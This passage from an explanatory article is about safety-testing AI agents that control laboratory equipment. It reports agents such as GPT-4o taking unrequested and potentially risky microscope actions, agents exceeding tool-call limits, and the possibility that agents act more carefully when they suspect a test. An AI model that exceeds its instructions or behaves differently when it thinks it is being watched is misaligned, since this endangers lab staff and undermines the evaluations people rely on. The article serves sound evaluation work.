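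GPT-4o completed 65% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 about 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than GPT-4o, although it had led earlier tests of knowledge about materials. Questions about materials would not have revealed its main problem, which was giving work to the wrong part of the system, for example by sending an experiment to the component that analyses data.

Some agents failed by doing more than they were told. When instructed only to change the cantilever, the flexible arm that holds the tip, GPT-4o also made potentially risky tip movements. It also took extra actions when asked to capture an image and calculate friction, and other models behaved similarly. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents may act from memory instead of following the instruction. A test made up only of harmful requests would have missed this behaviour because the instructions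 were harmless.

It is unclear how often these departures happen. The preprint attributes a 15% error rate to GPT-4o's failures to follow instructions, but its error categories add up to 38.3%, while the stated total is 29%. The models are also several generations old. The study shows that this kind of failure happens on real equipment, but not how often it would happen with a current agent.

In response, the team withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and let the agent write new code only for image analysis. In one reported check, a user then told the agent to install outside software, and it failed to do so, as intended. Withholding documentation is weaker protection than having the control software reject the command.

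The closest follow-up, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026), used X-ray microscopes and newer models. Johnson and Abshire, who work for the microscope maker ZEISS, ran 53 tests on 105 versions of an agent, for 1,949 runs in total in a simulator and on real microscopes. A run passed only if it met every requirement, which could include a correct measurement, the expected actions and limits on time and tool use. Systems with two agents exceeded those limits more often than single agents did. Johnson and Abshire connect this with earlier reports of agents that keep acting after finishing the task.

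That supports the atomic force microscope result but doesn't replicate it, because exceeding a limit on tool calls isn't the same as making a forbidden movement. The two studies disagree about teams of agents. Mandal and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time in a multi-agent system and 58% as a single agent, but they compared the two on only ten tasks. Johnson and Abshire found no consistent advantage to using multiple agents.

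Researchers also examined whether results on known tests could predict results on new ones. They trained a statistical model on the agents' settings and past results to rank runs by likelihood of success. For new versions of the agent on familiar tests, the model ranked a successful run above a failed one about 78% of the time. For unfamiliar tests, the figure was only 55%, compared with 50% by chance. A laboratory therefore needs to test an agent on the work it will do, since good results elsewhere may not carry over.

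### A test of the whole laboratory

None of these studies tests a complete laboratory, where a hazard screen, a reviewer and an interlock may each catch hazards the agent misses. A laboratory that plans to let an agent run reactions overnight can use the methods above to test its whole system.

The test needs safe, risky and ambiguous proposals. Safe ones can come from past experiments, and should include some that look alarming but are fine, such as an oxidiser in a 0.2-millilitre well. Risky ones should cover different hazards, including an incompatible pair of chemicals, a gas-producing reaction in a closed vessel and a waste bottle that still holds the wrong liquid. Ambiguous ones leave out a fact that determines whether the experiment is safe, such as a vessel's pressure rating, so the agent should ask for it or escalate.

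Chemists should agree on the right response to each proposal before the agent is tested. Some proposals will turn out to be poor tests. Lin and colleagues discarded 500 of their 1,500 draft questions after other groups of experts tried to answer them without seeing the solutions.

A user can submit many of the proposals, but the agent should generate some of the risky ones itself. For example, the laboratory could set a goal for which past results point towards a temperature above the limit. This would test whether the agent recognises a hazard in its own idea.

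The laboratory can run the test with harmless stand-ins. For example, the software's inventory can list a flammable solvent and an oxidiser while the bottles contain coloured water, and a simulated sensor can report a rising temperature while the real vessel stays cool. To test how the agent responds to misuse, the safety office can list a harmless dye as a controlled substance in a test copy of the register, so nobody has to write a dangerous protocol. Afterwards, staff must remove every false label and record, because a bottle of water labelled as a solvent could cause an accident.

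The test should also require the agent and the reviewer to deal with equipment faults, such as the missing plate in the Carnegie Mellon trials or the communication failures in Zhang and colleagues' planned experiment.

Suppose, with invented results, that a laboratory tests two agents and compares them with a program that refuses everything.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
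| Missed hazards, out of 100 risky proposals | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 200 safe proposals | 6 | 70 | 200 |
| Correct questions or escalations, out of 100 ambiguous proposals | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Useful experiments completed, out of 200 safe proposals | 184 | 125 | 0 |

The program that refuses everything misses no hazards, but it is useless. Agent B missed one of the 100 risky proposals and agent A missed four, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance. B would send 35% of safe work to a reviewer, who might soon start approving proposals without reading them. If the laboratory can add an outside check for the kinds of hazard that A missed, A may be the better choice.

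The laboratory should also record what stopped each hazard. If the agent refuses all 100 risky proposals, none reach the screen, the reviewer or the interlocks, so the test provides no evidence that they work. Two of the checks in the Toronto campaign went untested for this reason. The laboratory can test each later check by sending the same proposals straight to it, with the stand-ins still in place.

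### What zero failures prove

Suppose the system stops every hazard in the test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely will often pass a short test. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

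The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more, and the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%. The three successful DNA assemblies in *ABC-Bench* are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and the ten correct choices in *Labference* are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

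For missed hazards, n counts only the hazardous trials. If a laboratory ran 300 experiments without an accident, but only ten were dangerous, it has shown only that the system misses fewer than about 26% of hazards.

The accident rate also depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example of alerts, and the system misses at most 1% of dangerous proposals, then at most one proposal in a million is both dangerous and missed. That may be acceptable for a small fire, but it wouldn't be for the release of a pathogen. Lowering the bound on missed hazards to one in a million dangerous proposals would take about three million hazardous trials without a miss.

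### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If a laboratory sends an agent the same request 300 times, the agent may well give nearly the same answer each time, and the laboratory would then learn little more than it would from one trial. Johnson and Abshire acknowledge that repeated runs of the same task in their study were not fully independent.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent trials a repetitive test is worth:

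effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of times each scenario is repeated, and ρ is the correlation between repeats, which ranges from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (identical results). If a laboratory runs 30 scenarios ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5.3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much information as 30 independent trials.

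A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is then to count scenarios instead of runs. Even different scenarios may share a weakness if one person wrote them all or produced them from one template. Repeated runs are still useful, because a single run would probably miss the problem in an agent that handles a hazard correctly nine times out of ten.

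### Agents that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, a clean test record is poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, however many trials it includes.

An agent may realise it is being tested if it looks up an invented chemical and finds no record of it, or if it receives 100 dangerous requests in an afternoon. Bottles of water labelled with real chemical names are more convincing stand-ins. The laboratory can also hide a few test proposals among routine work, as it would plant errors for human reviewers. If the agent misses hazards more often in these proposals than in the main test, the main test was probably too easy to recognise.

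Hidden tests accumulate slowly. If 1% of requests are tests, the laboratory needs 30,000 requests to get 300 tests, so it makes sense to run most trials openly and use the hidden ones as a comparison. The equipment checks don't need to be hidden, because a relief valve responds to pressure whether or not the agent suspects a test.

### Testing again after an update

An update can change an agent's behaviour, so the count of trials should restart whenever the agent gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool. Johnson and Abshire advise caution about the comparisons in their study, partly because the model, prompt, software and hardware changed during it.

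After updating an agent, a laboratory can begin with a fixed set of easy tests that the old version always passed. Nearly every version passed many of the basic microscope tests, which made them useless for choosing between agents but makes a failure after an update a clear sign that something has broken. The laboratory also needs new scenarios each time, because its staff may gradually adjust the agent's instructions to suit the old ones, or the old ones may end up in a model's training data.

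At ten minutes each, 300 trials on real equipment would take 50 hours. The laboratory could run most of them in simulation and perhaps 30 on the robots. But only the robot trials can test for faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as the film of dye inside VERID's pipette tips, and 30 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. The laboratory can keep using the old version until the new one has passed. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the new one should start with low-risk experiments, with a person approving each protocol.
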